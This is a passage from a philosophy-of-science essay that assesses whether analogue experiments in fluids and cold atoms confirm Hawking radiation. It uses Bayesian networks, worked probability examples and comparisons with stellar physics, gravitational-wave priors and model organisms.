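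The circularity charge seems partly correct. The network assumes that the two systems tend to succeed or fail together, though it does not assume its conclusion, and the experiments cannot provide a reason to accept that assumption. A universality argument that covered black holes would provide one, so the weakness of the existing arguments and Field's conditions on better ones matter. Without such an argument, a physicist's choice of column is a prior judgement, and Linnemann and Wüthrich point out that in frontier research more data often fail to bring people with different priors into agreement.

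Two other arguments by Crowther and colleagues do less well against the network. In one, they distinguish two claims:

- A general claim: anything that our current theory of black holes accurately describes will radiate.
- A claim about the world: actual black holes radiate.

Critics say that analogue experiments can confirm only the general claim that any system the theory accurately describes will radiate. If "accurately describes" covers the shortest waves as well, Hawking's derivation already makes that claim nearly certain, and the experiments do little more than check the mathematics. If it covers only ordinary wavelengths, the general claim is uncertain, and evidence for it could also support the claim that black holes radiate. Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.6 of describing black holes at ordinary wavelengths, and that experiments raise the probability of the general claim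 from 0.5 to 0.8 without affecting the 0.6. The probability that both are true rises from 0.30 to 0.48, and if both are true, black holes radiate. To reject this argument, a critic has to say that the experiments support only the part of the general claim that concerns fluids.

Their other argument uses an example from the philosophy of mind. A functionalist thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of, and gives this a probability of 0.75. A dualist gives it 0.01. Both observe thousands of humans, and each observation is supposed to slightly raise the probability that the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious. The dualist objects that observing humans does not address the question.

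The dualist is right, but the network gives the same result. Both philosophers expect humans to be conscious whether or not functionalism is true, so the observations have a likelihood ratio of 1 and Delta is zero. The example is more troubling when we apply it to the condensate. Crowther and colleagues say that solid theory and experiment already support the models of the laboratory systems. If they are right, physicists should expect success there whether or not X is true. Suppose P(A|X) is 0.99 and P(A|¬X) is 0.95, with the other numbers as in the running example. A success then raises the probability of M by only 0.006. In a case like this, Dardashti and colleagues are right that we learn less about black holes from an experiment when physicists are more confident about the fundamental physics of the medium. The objection that physicists would expect success anyway does not depend on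 the charge of circularity, and for such media it may be stronger than that charge.

### Nuclear reactions inside stars

Evans and Thébault reject the idea that inaccessible targets are beyond the reach of experiment. They divide phenomena that we cannot directly perceive into three groups. Physicists can manipulate some, such as the spin of an electron. They cannot manipulate others, such as the merger of two black holes, but do receive signals from them. They receive no signal they could measure, either in principle or in practice, from the last group. Hawking radiation from black holes is in this group, and Evans and Thébault argue that the light nuclear reactions produce in the core of a star is too. A photon there travels about a centimetre before it interacts with surrounding matter, and the starlight we see comes from the surface layers.

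Physicists nevertheless know which reactions power the stars. Stars like the Sun are powered mainly by the proton–proton chain, which turns hydrogen into helium, and much larger stars by the CNO cycle, which does the same with carbon as a catalyst. A rule that no experiment can support a claim about an inaccessible target would exclude this knowledge, or at least the part of it that concerns light in the core.

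The evidence came in stages. Astronomers compared the spectra of stars and interstellar gas with laboratory spectra to work out how common each isotope is. They estimated stars' lifespans and core temperatures from their masses, brightness and surface temperatures. Physicists measured the rates of nuclear reactions in particle accelerators. George Gamow's 1930s proposals failed these tests because they implied the wrong amounts of lithium, beryllium and helium isotopes, or reactions that were too fast or too slow. The proton–proton chain and the CNO cycle passed the tests. Evans and Thébault think this was enough to make the theory well supported, by which they mean that scientists could treat its consequences as likely to be true.

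Neutrinos later gave physicists a more direct test. They hardly interact with matter, so they escape from the Sun's core and some reach detectors on Earth. The first measurements, in 1968, did not match the prediction. Measurement and prediction agreed only after physicists realised that neutrinos change type on the way and built detectors sensitive to the different types. According to Evans and Thébault, this evidence moved the theory from well supported to established.

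Each stage assumes that nuclei and neutrinos behave the same way in a laboratory as in a star. Evans and Thébault defend this assumption by what they call inductive triangulation, which uses one kind of inductive reasoning to support another. For example, someone may doubt that all electrons are alike but accept that nature works the same way in different places. We can then point out that the distant electrons observed so far have resembled local ones. This argument would not convince someone who rejected all induction, but nobody in the debate about black holes does that.

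Evans and Thébault think the inference from a fluid to a black hole has a very similar form, with a universality argument supporting the assumption that the two are alike. They see good reasons to expect that the next generation of analogue experiments will make the theory of Hawking radiation well supported, which is a much bolder claim than Theorem 1.

The star is a good counterexample to a blanket rule about inaccessible targets, but a poor model for the black hole. Light from the star's core never reaches us, but the star's mass, brightness, spectrum and lifetime all depend on what happens there, so observing them could show Gamow's proposals to be wrong. In the terms of the earlier table, astronomers had observations of both the star and the laboratory, and could check whether the two agreed. The assumption that protons are alike has also succeeded in a vast number of cases. There is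 no comparable record of short-wave physics proving harmless in both a fluid and a gravitational field.

### Mountains on the Moon

Nappo and Cangiotti use a much older case, Galileo's inference that the Moon has mountains. In 1609 and 1610 Galileo saw bright points in the dark part of the Moon, close to the boundary with the lit part. Over a few hours they grew and joined the lit part. On Earth, the rising Sun reaches mountain tops before it reaches the valleys, and Galileo concluded that the same thing was happening on the Moon. Some of the points were about a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the boundary. If we take the Moon's radius as 1,000 miles, this distance is 100 miles, and by Pythagoras' theorem a peak there must be at least √(1,000² + 100²) − 1,000, or about 5 miles, high to catch the light. Galileo estimated the height at more than four miles.

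Nobody could go to the Moon to check for mountains, and many of Galileo's contemporaries believed that heavenly bodies were perfectly smooth and made of a substance not found on Earth. By the standard of Crowther and colleagues, critics could have accused Galileo of assuming that earthly reasoning about mountains applied to the Moon, but few people today would say that he had no evidence for mountains there.

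Galileo, however, was observing the target itself, the Moon. The bright points, their growth and their distance from the boundary were all facts about the Moon that could have been different. If the points had stayed the same size as the Sun rose, that would have counted against the comparison with mountains. The case shows that one can support a claim that two systems are alike without first establishing it by other means, but not that one can do so by observing only one of them.

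Evans and Thébault also mention experiments in which physicists squeeze iron in a diamond cell and heat it with lasers to learn about the cores of planets. This case is closer to the fluid experiments in one respect, since nobody can collect a sample from the Earth's core. But earthquakes send waves through the core that give seismologists evidence of what it is made of, and experimenters can match its pressure and temperature.

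| Target | What nobody could observe | What people could observe of the target |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon in 1610 | Its mountains at close range | Bright points that grew as the Sun rose |
| The Earth's core | The iron itself | Earthquake waves that pass through it |
| A star's core | The light from nuclear reactions | Mass, brightness, spectrum and neutrinos |
| A black hole | Hawking radiation | Gravity and mergers, but nothing yet that reveals the short waves at the horizon |

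In *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), Nappo and Cangiotti argue that, without implausibly strong empirical assumptions, the inference Dardashti and colleagues describe is a weak form of generalising from observed instances to the next one. They still think that analogue experiments can confirm certain aspects of Hawking's prediction, but they base this on what they take to be a material analogy between fluids and black holes rather than on universality.

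### Crowther's later position

Some of the critics have since narrowed the charge. *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments*, an abstract for a 2022 philosophy of science conference, repeats that the argument of Dardashti and colleagues is circular, but limits the charge to targets that are inaccessible "in some epistemically relevant sense". One could therefore argue that a star's core is accessible in that sense.

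In a later solo paper, Crowther no longer defines analogue experiments by the inaccessibility of their targets. She argues that this definition ruled out confirmation from the start, and that it conflicts with the common belief that conventional experiments can aim at knowledge of inaccessible targets. She now holds that analogue experiments are not special, and that each is either a conventional experiment or a material analogy and can be assessed as such.

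This brings Crowther close to Evans and Thébault on the general principle, but she still sees particular difficulties for Hawking radiation because of what physicists cannot find out about black holes. The examples of the stars and the Moon do not resolve that objection, since it concerns black holes specifically and not inaccessible targets in general. To answer it, defenders would need some evidence or theory about black holes that makes the right-hand column of the earlier table more reasonable than the middle one.

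## How far the result depends on the prior probabilities

A Bayesian result is prior-sensitive if moderate changes to the prior probabilities change it a lot. Without evidence from black holes themselves, physicists have to judge how strongly M depends on X, and may judge differently.

More data usually removes this dependence on the prior. Suppose one physicist starts with a probability of 0.2 for X and another with 0.8. Both accept the success rates of the running example, 0.76 if X is true and 0.41 if it is false. After ten successes in independent media, the first physicist's probability is 0.992 and the second's is 0.9995, so they nearly agree. This only happens if neither starts at 0 or 1 and both agree on how probable the evidence is if X is true and if it is false. They also need enough data, which frontier research often lacks. Linnemann and Wüthrich looked at how physicists in one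 such field, gravitational-wave astronomy, deal with the problem.

### Weighing black holes with few data

Most of the gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime) that detectors have picked up since 2015 came from pairs of merging black holes. Astronomers use the signal to estimate the masses, spins and distance of the pair, and they need a prior for each quantity. At first they had hardly any earlier mergers to go by, so they mostly chose priors that expressed ignorance. They reported that some estimates depended on this choice, and they tried other priors to see how much. Estimates of the spins and the ratio of the two masses were the most sensitive, because these quantities affect the signal least. Astronomers treated this as a reason to collect more data.

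With a catalogue of mergers, they could choose a better prior. They treat the events as draws from one population, infer how masses are distributed in it, and use that distribution as the prior for each event. Someone still has to use judgement to choose the distribution's general shape.

The merger GW170729, observed in July 2017, shows how much the prior can matter. Linnemann and Wüthrich say that the mass estimate for its heavier black hole fell from 45 to 38 solar masses under a population-based prior. The paper they cite, *The Most Massive Binary Black Hole Detections* (Fishbach, Farr and Holz, 2019), reports a larger drop, from 51.2 solar masses (range about 40 to 67) under the default prior to 38.9 (range about 34 to 46) under the population-based one. The figure of 45 may come from the same paper's approximate upper limit for black holes in this population. *Parameter estimation with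 the current generation of phenomenological waveform models* (2021) also finds central values just above 50 in several analyses that don't use a population-based prior.

Fishbach and colleagues point out that the lower figure depends on their model describing the population reasonably well, so not everyone has to accept it. But they give a good reason for using the other events. Noise makes some black holes look heavier than they are, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the size of the catalogue. With 100 detections from a population whose true limit was 45 solar masses, the heaviest black hole would commonly appear to have 70 or more.

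Claims based on the same data can differ in how much they depend on the prior. The claim that the heavier black hole in GW170729 exceeded 45 solar masses looks likely under one prior and unlikely under the other, but the claim that it exceeded 30 solar masses looks likely under both.

Some conclusions about GW190521, an even heavier merger, also depend on the prior more than others. According to *Population-informed priors in gravitational-wave astronomy* (2021), a population prior makes more difference to this event than to any other in a catalogue of about 50. Yet *Population Properties of Compact Objects from the Second LIGO-Virgo Gravitational-Wave Transient Catalog* (2020) finds with 99 per cent credibility that the event's heavier black hole exceeds 67 solar masses, and that this conclusion is robust to the choice of prior. It is less clear whether that black hole lies in the range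 of masses that collapsing stars are not expected to leave behind. *Minding the gap* (2020) applied a population prior only to the lighter black hole and found significant support for the heavier one lying above the range. So astronomers can also disagree about which changes of prior are reasonable.

Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that a positive Delta is necessary but not sufficient for confirmation. Scientists must also have high confidence in the priors, and the result must not be too sensitive to them. The more sensitive the result is, the more confidence scientists need in the priors. A large Delta that rests on doubtful priors is therefore a reason to investigate further. Linnemann and Wüthrich base this conclusion on a single case study, and they invite readers who doubt that it generalises to treat its generality as an assumption.

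### Varying only the gap

The formula for Delta multiplies the fluid experiment's entire contribution by the gap between P(M|X) and P(M|¬X). The rows of the table differ in this gap but share the same experiment, the same prior for X, and the same prior probability of M, 0.58.

| P(M given X) | P(M given ¬X) | Gap | Delta after one success | Limit of Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.108 | 0.32 |
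| 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.64 | −0.1 | −0.014 | −0.04 |

A gap of zero represents Harlow's position. A negative gap is hard to motivate.

More data cannot settle this disagreement. The physicists in the first and fourth rows start with the same confidence in M, but after ten successes the first is at 0.90 and the other is still at 0.58. The experiments have made them disagree about M, even if they now agree almost perfectly about X.

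Successes raise the probability of X but do not change the values the physicist assigned to P(M|X) and P(M|¬X). Similarly, a medical researcher can measure how common heart disease is among smokers and non-smokers only by examining hearts, not by checking more fingers for tobacco stains. Admitting uncertainty about the difference between P(M|X) and P(M|¬X) does not help either. A physicist who thinks that differences of 0.8 and 0 are equally likely gets a Delta of 0.054 from one success, and still thinks them equally likely after ten.

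Treating the black hole as one more member of a population of systems with horizons, as the astronomers treat a merger as one of a population of mergers, assumes that it belongs with the others. If it does, successes in water, atoms and glass would suggest that thermal spectra are common in this population and that a black hole probably has one too. Fishbach and colleagues could check whether GW170729 belonged with the other mergers by comparing its observed mass with the masses their model predicted, and they found that it was not an outlier. The same check on a black hole's horizon would need a measurement that depends on the short waves there, and nobody has such a measurement.

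The result depends less on the prior for X. Linnemann and Wüthrich consider the result highly sensitive to this prior too, but in the running example Delta stays between 0.09 and 0.12 for any P(X) from 0.2 to 0.7. Dardashti and colleagues plotted their results for three priors for X but kept the gap at 0.8 throughout, even though further experiments can correct the prior for X but not the gap.

### The dilemma about priors

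Physicists could still support the gap with theory. Linnemann and Wüthrich argue that this leads to a dilemma.

If the theory is speculative, it does not justify enough confidence in the gap. They consider the existing universality arguments speculative and say that a positive Delta based on them would belong to an early, exploratory stage of research.

If the theory is well established and implies that black holes radiate as Hawking predicted, we should include it in our background knowledge. With T for the theory, the relevant quantity is

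Δ′ = P(M|E and T) − P(M|T).

P(M|T) is already close to 1, so Δ′ is close to zero and the fluid has nothing left to confirm.

This argument does not cover a theory that has some support but is not yet established. Whether such a theory helps depends on whether it implies M outright or implies only that black holes meet the conditions under which a result about short waves in fluids carries over to them. The table uses the fluid from the running example. For a theory that implies M, we assume the usual gap of 0.8 if the theory is false. For a theory that implies only that the conditions are met, as in the earlier example based on Unruh and Schützhold's assumptions, the gap is 0.8 if the theory is true, and M has a probability of 0.1 whatever X is if the theory is false.

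| Probability of the theory | Theory implies M: P(M) before | Delta | Theory implies only the link: P(M) before | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.108 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.081 | 0.22 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.054 | 0.34 | 0.054 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.027 | 0.46 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.108 |

The dilemma remains even if a theory that implies M has partial support. Delta is positive in the middle rows only because we assumed a gap for the case where the theory is false, and that gap is as speculative as before.

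If a theory implies only the link, however, a physicist learns more from the fluid the better supported the theory is. This holds even when the theory is certain, since X is still uncertain and the probability of M is therefore still 0.58. Linnemann and Wüthrich's second alternative omits this possibility by treating confidence in the gap as if it required confidence in M. Someone can be confident in the gap without being confident in M, just as a doctor can know the rates of heart disease among smokers and non-smokers very precisely without knowing whether a particular patient smokes.

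The dilemma also fits badly with their account of scientific practice. If confidence and sensitivity trade off, a moderately supported prior should be enough for a moderately sensitive result. They also accept that confidence can come from a theoretically well-controlled context, so an argument is not disqualified just for being theoretical.

They reply that nobody has empirical support for such a theory of black holes, and given Field's two conditions, they doubt that anyone could get such support without knowing the full microscopic theory. The dilemma therefore fails as a general argument against analogue confirmation, but its first half fairly describes the case for Hawking radiation in 2026.

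### Three claims about confirmation

People who disagree about whether analogue experiments "confirm" Hawking radiation may have different claims in mind:

- The probability of M rises, by however little.
- It rises a lot.
- It rises under every reasonable choice of priors.

A large rise in the probability of M can disappear under a different prior, as in the first row of the table of gaps, while a tiny rise can remain. If every reasonable gap lay between 0.05 and 0.8, a success would always raise the probability of M, but by anything from 0.007 to 0.108. If a gap of zero is also reasonable, a success might not raise the probability at all.

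The main authors take the following positions on the first two claims.

| Work | Some rise | A large rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dardashti and colleagues, informal argument | Defend | Defend |
| Thébault | Defends | Defends |
| Dardashti and colleagues, Bayesian network | Defend | Leave room for it |
| Field | Accepts | Denies |
| *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* | Denied | Denied |
| Linnemann and Wüthrich | Not enough for confirmation | Not enough for confirmation |

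The earlier statement that the support can be "conclusive" comes from Thébault's 2016 preprint. Nappo and Cangiotti quote the 2019 printed version, which has "substantial" instead and is therefore closer to the network paper. Thébault also distinguishes the type of evidence from its strength. An analogue experiment might provide the same type of evidence as a conventional one, but less of it.

Linnemann and Wüthrich read the network paper as claiming only a slight rise in probability, because it denies that the support can be conclusive. This reading seems too modest. A rise can fall short of conclusive and still be large, as a limit of 0.32 would be. Dardashti and colleagues also write of a clear route for "strong inductive support" from the fluid to the black hole, though they prove only that there is some rise.

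Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich reject confirmation of any size because they object to the arrow from X to M itself. Removing the arrow from the network has the same effect as setting the gap to zero.

Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) focus on the third claim. They reserve the term "incremental confirmation" for small rises in probability with secure priors, so they would not apply even that term to a large Delta with unreliable priors. By the usual Bayesian definition, any rise counts as incremental confirmation, so their disagreement with Dardashti and colleagues is partly about what the term means.

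The remaining disagreement is about whether a physicist should accept the conditions of Theorem 1, above all the condition that the gap is positive.

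## Rival accounts: material analogy and empirical types

Arguments other than universality might also give reason to think that P(M|X) is greater than P(M|¬X). Nappo and Cangiotti look for such a reason in physical similarities between black holes and fluids. Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault study a different type of analogue experiment, in which researchers can test the target under some conditions but not others.

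### Hesse's three requirements

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished formal from material analogies in 1963. Two systems are formally analogous if the same mathematical theory fits both. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the fluid flow times a constant. In a material analogy, people can recognise the similarities before they draw the inference, and not only by comparing equations. People noticed that echoes resemble reflections long before they had detailed theories of sound and light.

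A formal analogy can be worthless as evidence. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

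Hesse set three requirements for a good argument from analogy:

- Materiality: the known similarities are material.
- Relevance: the known similarities are causally relevant to the predicted one.
- No critical difference: there is no known difference that undermines the analogy.

In Hesse's view, the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid failed the last requirement once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved. Bartha thinks the requirements are broadly right but too strict. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods. The materiality requirement also has exceptions. The philosopher Doreen Fraser argues that physicists carried renormalisation group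 methods between statistical mechanics and quantum field theory on the basis of formal analogies alone.

Dardashti and colleagues say that analogue experiments involve no material analogy, because a fluid and a black hole have no physical property in common. Nappo and Cangiotti reply that Hesse did not require a shared physical property. She allowed for "analogue machines", which researchers build to imitate a target. The relations between a machine's parts matter, but its material does not. On their reading, a similarity is material if the scientific community already accepts it, whether or not the new inference succeeds. They sort the similarities roughly as follows.

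| What black holes and fluids have in common | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flow or spacetime creates a one-way surface | Material | Known |
| The surface is stable | Material | Known |
| Waves have a maximum speed | Material | Known |
| Physics at very short wavelengths can affect the waves | Material | Known |
| Equations of the same form | Formal | Known |
| A derivation that predicts radiation | Formal | Known |
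| Ingoing waves turn into outgoing ones near the horizon | Material | Unknown |

Physicists can recognise the known material similarities without accepting Hawking's framework, so using them does not beg the question against someone who doubts it.

Nappo and Cangiotti give two arguments that these similarities are relevant. One is that the derivations for black holes and fluids both yield thermal radiation without specifying how the waves escape the horizon. If the fluid radiates even though its derivation fails at short wavelengths, the failure does not invalidate the prediction of radiation for the fluid. Since waves travel so similarly in the two systems, there is then a serious possibility that a similar failure does not invalidate the prediction for black holes either.

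The other argument, which comes from Unruh, treats a horizon as an amplifier. An amplifier that multiplies its input by A has to mix in noise from a second channel, multiplied by B, and quantum theory requires that A² − B² = 1. In units where ħ and Boltzmann's constant are 1, the noise that comes out at frequency ω has the temperature

T = −ω / [2 ln(B/A)].

For a black hole, B/A is the ratio w/u = e^(−πω/κ) from Unruh and Schützhold's calculation. Its logarithm is −πω/κ, which gives the Hawking temperature, κ/2π. An experimenter can measure amplification with ordinary classical waves, so on this argument even a stimulated experiment in water bears on the quantum effect.

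This argument does not establish that the spectrum is thermal. The formula gives a temperature for any such amplifier at any frequency, but the spectrum is thermal only if that temperature is the same at all frequencies. This requires B/A to depend on frequency exactly as Hawking's framework predicts, and unknown physics at short wavelengths could change that dependence.

The requirement of no critical difference is the hardest to assess. In a fluid, dispersion stops the waves from shrinking, but nobody knows what stops them in a black hole. Nappo and Cangiotti think this ignorance is not a critical difference. They point out that Hawking-like radiation occurs with both moderate and strong dispersion, and that physicists have devised other mechanisms that preserve it. They quote Unruh's remark that something could make black holes behave differently, but that "it is hard to imagine what that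 something could be".

Unruh did imagine some possibilities in the counter-examples he constructed with Schützhold. We may also know of no critical difference only because nobody knows the relevant physics, and a common guideline is that an analogy is weaker the less we know about the two systems. Nappo and Cangiotti concede that results are more ambiguous when dispersion is very weak. If dispersion at the Planck scale protects the spectrum of a black hole, an ordinary black hole is an extreme case of weak dispersion. Nappo and Cangiotti accept that the support from fluids is limited, and that only other means, such as direct observation, could significantly confirm Hawking radiation.

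### Old similarities and new results

Bartha doubts that an analogy can confirm a hypothesis at all. He distinguishes between raising the probability of a hypothesis and making it plausible in the sense that it deserves investigation. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a uniform hollow shell. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, follows an inverse-square law. Bartha reads this argument as showing that the idea was worth taking seriously, not as giving it any particular probability.

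One reason for the doubt is the problem of old evidence. Physicists have known since 1981 that the equations for fluids and black holes match. If someone is already certain of E, then P(E) = 1 and P(M|E) = P(M). The background knowledge behind P(M) already includes the known similarities, so listing them again cannot raise P(M).

The objection does not apply to an experiment whose result nobody knew in advance. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019), in *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, accept this reply, which they credit to Dardashti and colleagues. In the running example, a successful experiment had a probability of only 0.62 beforehand, so observing it could change the probability of M. The known similarities are instead a reason for choosing one value of P(M|X) − P(M|¬X) over another. Nappo and Cangiotti add that ordinary arguments from analogy can also use new evidence,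 such as the result of a drug trial on mice.

Bartha does not rule out inferences about inaccessible targets. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru. Modern Peruvian potters use such marks to identify their own pots when several of them share a kiln, so the old marks probably had the same purpose. Archaeologists cannot ask the Moche, so analogy may be the only way to learn what the marks were for. Bartha suggests in his encyclopedia entry that analogy may matter in the same way for inaccessible phenomena in cosmology.

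Bartha's later paper, *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* (2022), defends "quasi-formal" models of analogical reasoning. It responds partly to John Norton, who holds that every good analogy depends on particular facts about the case and that no general rule can replace them. Bartha considers his own models broadly compatible with Norton's view. They clarify an argument's structure and set basic requirements for it. In his account, the source must have a clear connection between the known features and the one we want to transfer, and there must be no critical reason why the same connection could not hold in the target.

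### A network with three variables

Nappo and Cangiotti also offer a Bayesian model. It has three variables:

- T: black holes radiate.
- B: across a range of systems that includes black holes and their analogues, the effect is robust to the details of what each system is made of.
- E: an experimenter observes the radiation in an analogue.

They assume the following conditions:

- C1: P(T) and P(E) are neither 0 nor 1.
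- C2: P(B) is neither 0 nor 1, and P(T|B) > P(T). Also, P(T|E and B) ≥ P(T|B), and P(T|E and ¬B) ≥ P(T|¬B).
- C3: P(E|B) > P(E|¬B).

To prove that E confirms T, we split P(T|E) into the cases where B is true and where it is false:

P(T|E) = P(B|E) × P(T|E and B) + P(¬B|E) × P(T|E and ¬B)

By the last two parts of C2, this is at least

P(B|E) × P(T|B) + P(¬B|E) × P(T|¬B).

The prior P(T) is the same expression with P(B) and P(¬B) in place of P(B|E) and P(¬B|E). Subtracting it gives

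P(T|E) − P(T) ≥ [P(B|E) − P(B)] × [P(T|B) − P(T|¬B)].

The first bracket is positive by C3 and the second by C2, so P(T|E) is greater than P(T).

This network looks simpler than the one with X, M, A and E, but we can turn that network into it by summing over A. We already did this in the proof of Theorem 1, where we found that the experiment succeeds with probability 0.76 if X is true and 0.41 if X is false. Once we have these two numbers we no longer need A, and the network becomes

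M ← X → E.

With B for X and T for M, this has the same structure as Nappo and Cangiotti's model. Delta is still 0.108, but without A we can no longer distinguish a bad model of the fluid from a bad apparatus.

Nappo and Cangiotti also prefer T to M because physicists want to know whether black holes radiate, not whether Hawking's framework is adequate. This preference is reasonable but does not affect the proof. The two accounts disagree mainly about why anyone should accept the shared variable. Dardashti and colleagues appeal to universality arguments, while Nappo and Cangiotti appeal to the material similarities.

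The accounts also differ on which experiments to do next. Nappo and Cangiotti would rather bring one experiment closer to the conditions of a black hole than repeat the effect in further media, which they think mainly helps to rule out other explanations of the signal. The structure of the network does not imply that either policy is better. A closer copy is more valuable if it increases the difference between P(E|B) and P(E|¬B), and a new medium is more valuable if its result is independent of the earlier ones.

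The last part of C2 is doubtful. Nappo and Cangiotti justify it by saying that E is irrelevant to T once we know that B is false. But if B is false, a success with the fluid makes it more likely that the shared assumption fails for the black hole. Even in the earlier table where the two systems tend to agree, Hawking's framework is adequate in 5 of the 30 possibilities in which B is false, but in none of the 10 that remain after a success. The condition therefore fails there, yet the success still confirms Hawking's framework overall, which shows that C1 to C3, though sufficient for confirmation, are not necessary.

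Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter noticed the same problem in the network of Dardashti and colleagues. If X only means that both hypotheses are true, then X does not make them independent. They recommend that X represent every relevant feature the two systems share. With two such features, X would have four values, one for each combination of the features being present or absent.

This solves the formal problem, but we still have to find out what the features are. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter suggest that when two systems are stably correlated, we can infer that some suitable X exists, because the correlation needs an explanation. But nobody has observed such a correlation between fluid and black hole horizons.

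### Cold atoms and superconductors

Researchers can sometimes observe how source and target are correlated under ordinary conditions and use the source to study conditions they cannot reach in the target. Evans and colleagues base their account on experiments of this type. They distinguish three ways in which two systems can be of the same type:

- Material type: they are made of the same things in the same arrangement.
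- Empirical type: under specified conditions, equivalent experiments on them give similar results.
- Universality type: they are made of different things but behave similarly, and the behaviour does not depend on the difference.

Two samples of water are of the same material type, while the fluid and the black hole are supposed to be of the same universality type. Evans and colleagues argue that researchers can sometimes show that two systems are of the same empirical type without relying on shared material or a universality argument.

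Their source system is a gas of rubidium atoms, cooled to very low temperatures, in a lattice of laser light. The atoms sit in the lattice rather like eggs in a box, except that they can hop to neighbouring sites. They are bosons, particles that can share a quantum state, and the Bose–Hubbard model describes them. Its energy operator is

H = −J Σ b†ⱼbₖ + U Σ b†ⱼb†ⱼbⱼbⱼ + Σ μⱼb†ⱼbⱼ.

Here b†ⱼ adds an atom at site j and bⱼ removes one. The first sum runs over neighbouring sites and represents hopping, which lowers the energy by an amount set by J. The second represents the extra energy U when two atoms occupy the same site, and the last represents energy differences between sites. If J dominates, the atoms spread over the whole lattice and form a superfluid. If U dominates, each atom stays where it is, and the gas becomes a Mott insulator. Experimenters can tune these parameters with the lasers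 and a magnetic field, and they observed the transition between the two phases in 2002.

The same model describes some very different materials. Evans and colleagues discuss helium in porous glass, certain magnets, and Josephson junction arrays, which are grids of tiny superconducting islands. Pairs of electrons hop between the islands, and the charge on each island opposes the hopping. Experimenters have directly measured the arrays' transition between superconductor and insulator. They also expect the arrays to contain magnetic vortices that behave quantum mechanically, but stray charges, energy losses and unwanted particles make some of the arrays' behaviour very difficult or impossible to measure. The cold atoms are much easier to control and observe.

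The argument that the model also holds where nobody can test the array has two main premises:

- Q: quantum theory accurately describes the target throughout the range of conditions of interest.
- H: experiments on the target show that the model describes it in part of that range.

A further condition, R, is that there are theoretical reasons to expect the model to hold in the rest of the range. A century of experiments on quantum systems supports Q, and direct measurements on the arrays support H. Evans and colleagues claim that Q, H and R together support the conclusion much better than R does with only Q or only H. They describe the support as moderate and do not claim it equals that of a conventional experiment.

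None of these premises includes a result from the cold atoms. The premises are reasons to think that the array is a Bose–Hubbard system where calculation is too difficult, and the experiment on the atoms shows how such a system behaves there. In the black hole case, by contrast, the experiment on the fluid is itself supposed to make it more probable that the target's framework is adequate.

Measurements on both systems can also help to decide whether the systems tend to agree, which experiments on the source alone cannot do, however many there are. Suppose a physicist thinks the atoms and the array are equally likely to be unrelated or to tend to agree, the two columns of the earlier table. In either column, the prior probability that the model holds for the target is 0.75. A success with the atoms under new conditions raises that probability to about 0.81, midway between 0.75 (if the systems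 are unrelated) and 0.875 (if they tend to agree).

Suppose the physicist first compares the systems under ten conditions accessible in both. The model works for both in eight cases and fails for both in two. If the same pattern of agreement holds throughout, these results are (70/60)⁸ × (15/5)² ≈ 31 times more probable if the systems tend to agree than if they are unrelated. The physicist is then about 97 per cent confident that they tend to agree, and the same success with the atoms raises the probability for the array to 0.87. A shared failure is much stronger evidence than a shared success here, because unrelated systems would rarely fail together.

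Black holes have no counterpart of H that concerns Hawking radiation. Evans and colleagues say the support in such a case might be close to zero, which is more cautious than the position Thébault took with Evans in the paper about stars.

### Animals and common ancestry

Biologists who study a disease in mice have an advantage over physicists who study black holes in water, because mice and humans inherited much of their biology from the same ancestors, while water and black holes have no such shared history. Nappo and Cangiotti cite the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who say that researchers use a model organism to represent a wider class of organisms. Nappo and Cangiotti identify common ancestry as a key reason to expect results from the model organism to apply to others in that class. A Bayesian network can represent this ancestry as an actual common cause of the two systems'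 features.

Shared ancestry does not guarantee that a particular result will carry over from one species to another, since species also diverge. In the 1930s the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann saw that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, as only morphine had been known to do, and guessed that it would also relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans were needed to confirm the guess. Medical researchers do not know every property that might affect a drug's action, and one purpose of animal tests is to reveal reactions that no theory predicts.

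The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that an animal is a good model for humans in some respect, we seem to need to know already how humans behave in that respect. Steel proposes comparing the mechanisms in the two species at the stages where they are most likely to differ. Researchers can often do this without running the full experiment on people, for instance by studying human cells. Physicists have no similar way to examine the intermediate stages of what happens to short waves near a black hole.

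### Bayes and Jeffrey

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter use an imaginary antiviral drug, tested on rats, to ask whether evidence from one system should count as confirmation in another at all. They describe several problems with the idea:

- If any shared cause is enough, almost everything confirms almost everything else, because all present systems have the Big Bang as a common cause.
- Evidence can travel along a long and complicated path through a network and confirm a hypothesis to which it seems to have no real connection.
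- Suppose one drug has cured 80 per cent of human patients, and another has been tested only on rats but should, by the best estimate, also cure 80 per cent of humans. Most people would choose the first.
- Indirect evidence can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than direct evidence does. In their example, the probability rises by 0.053 with the indirect evidence and 0.048 with the direct.

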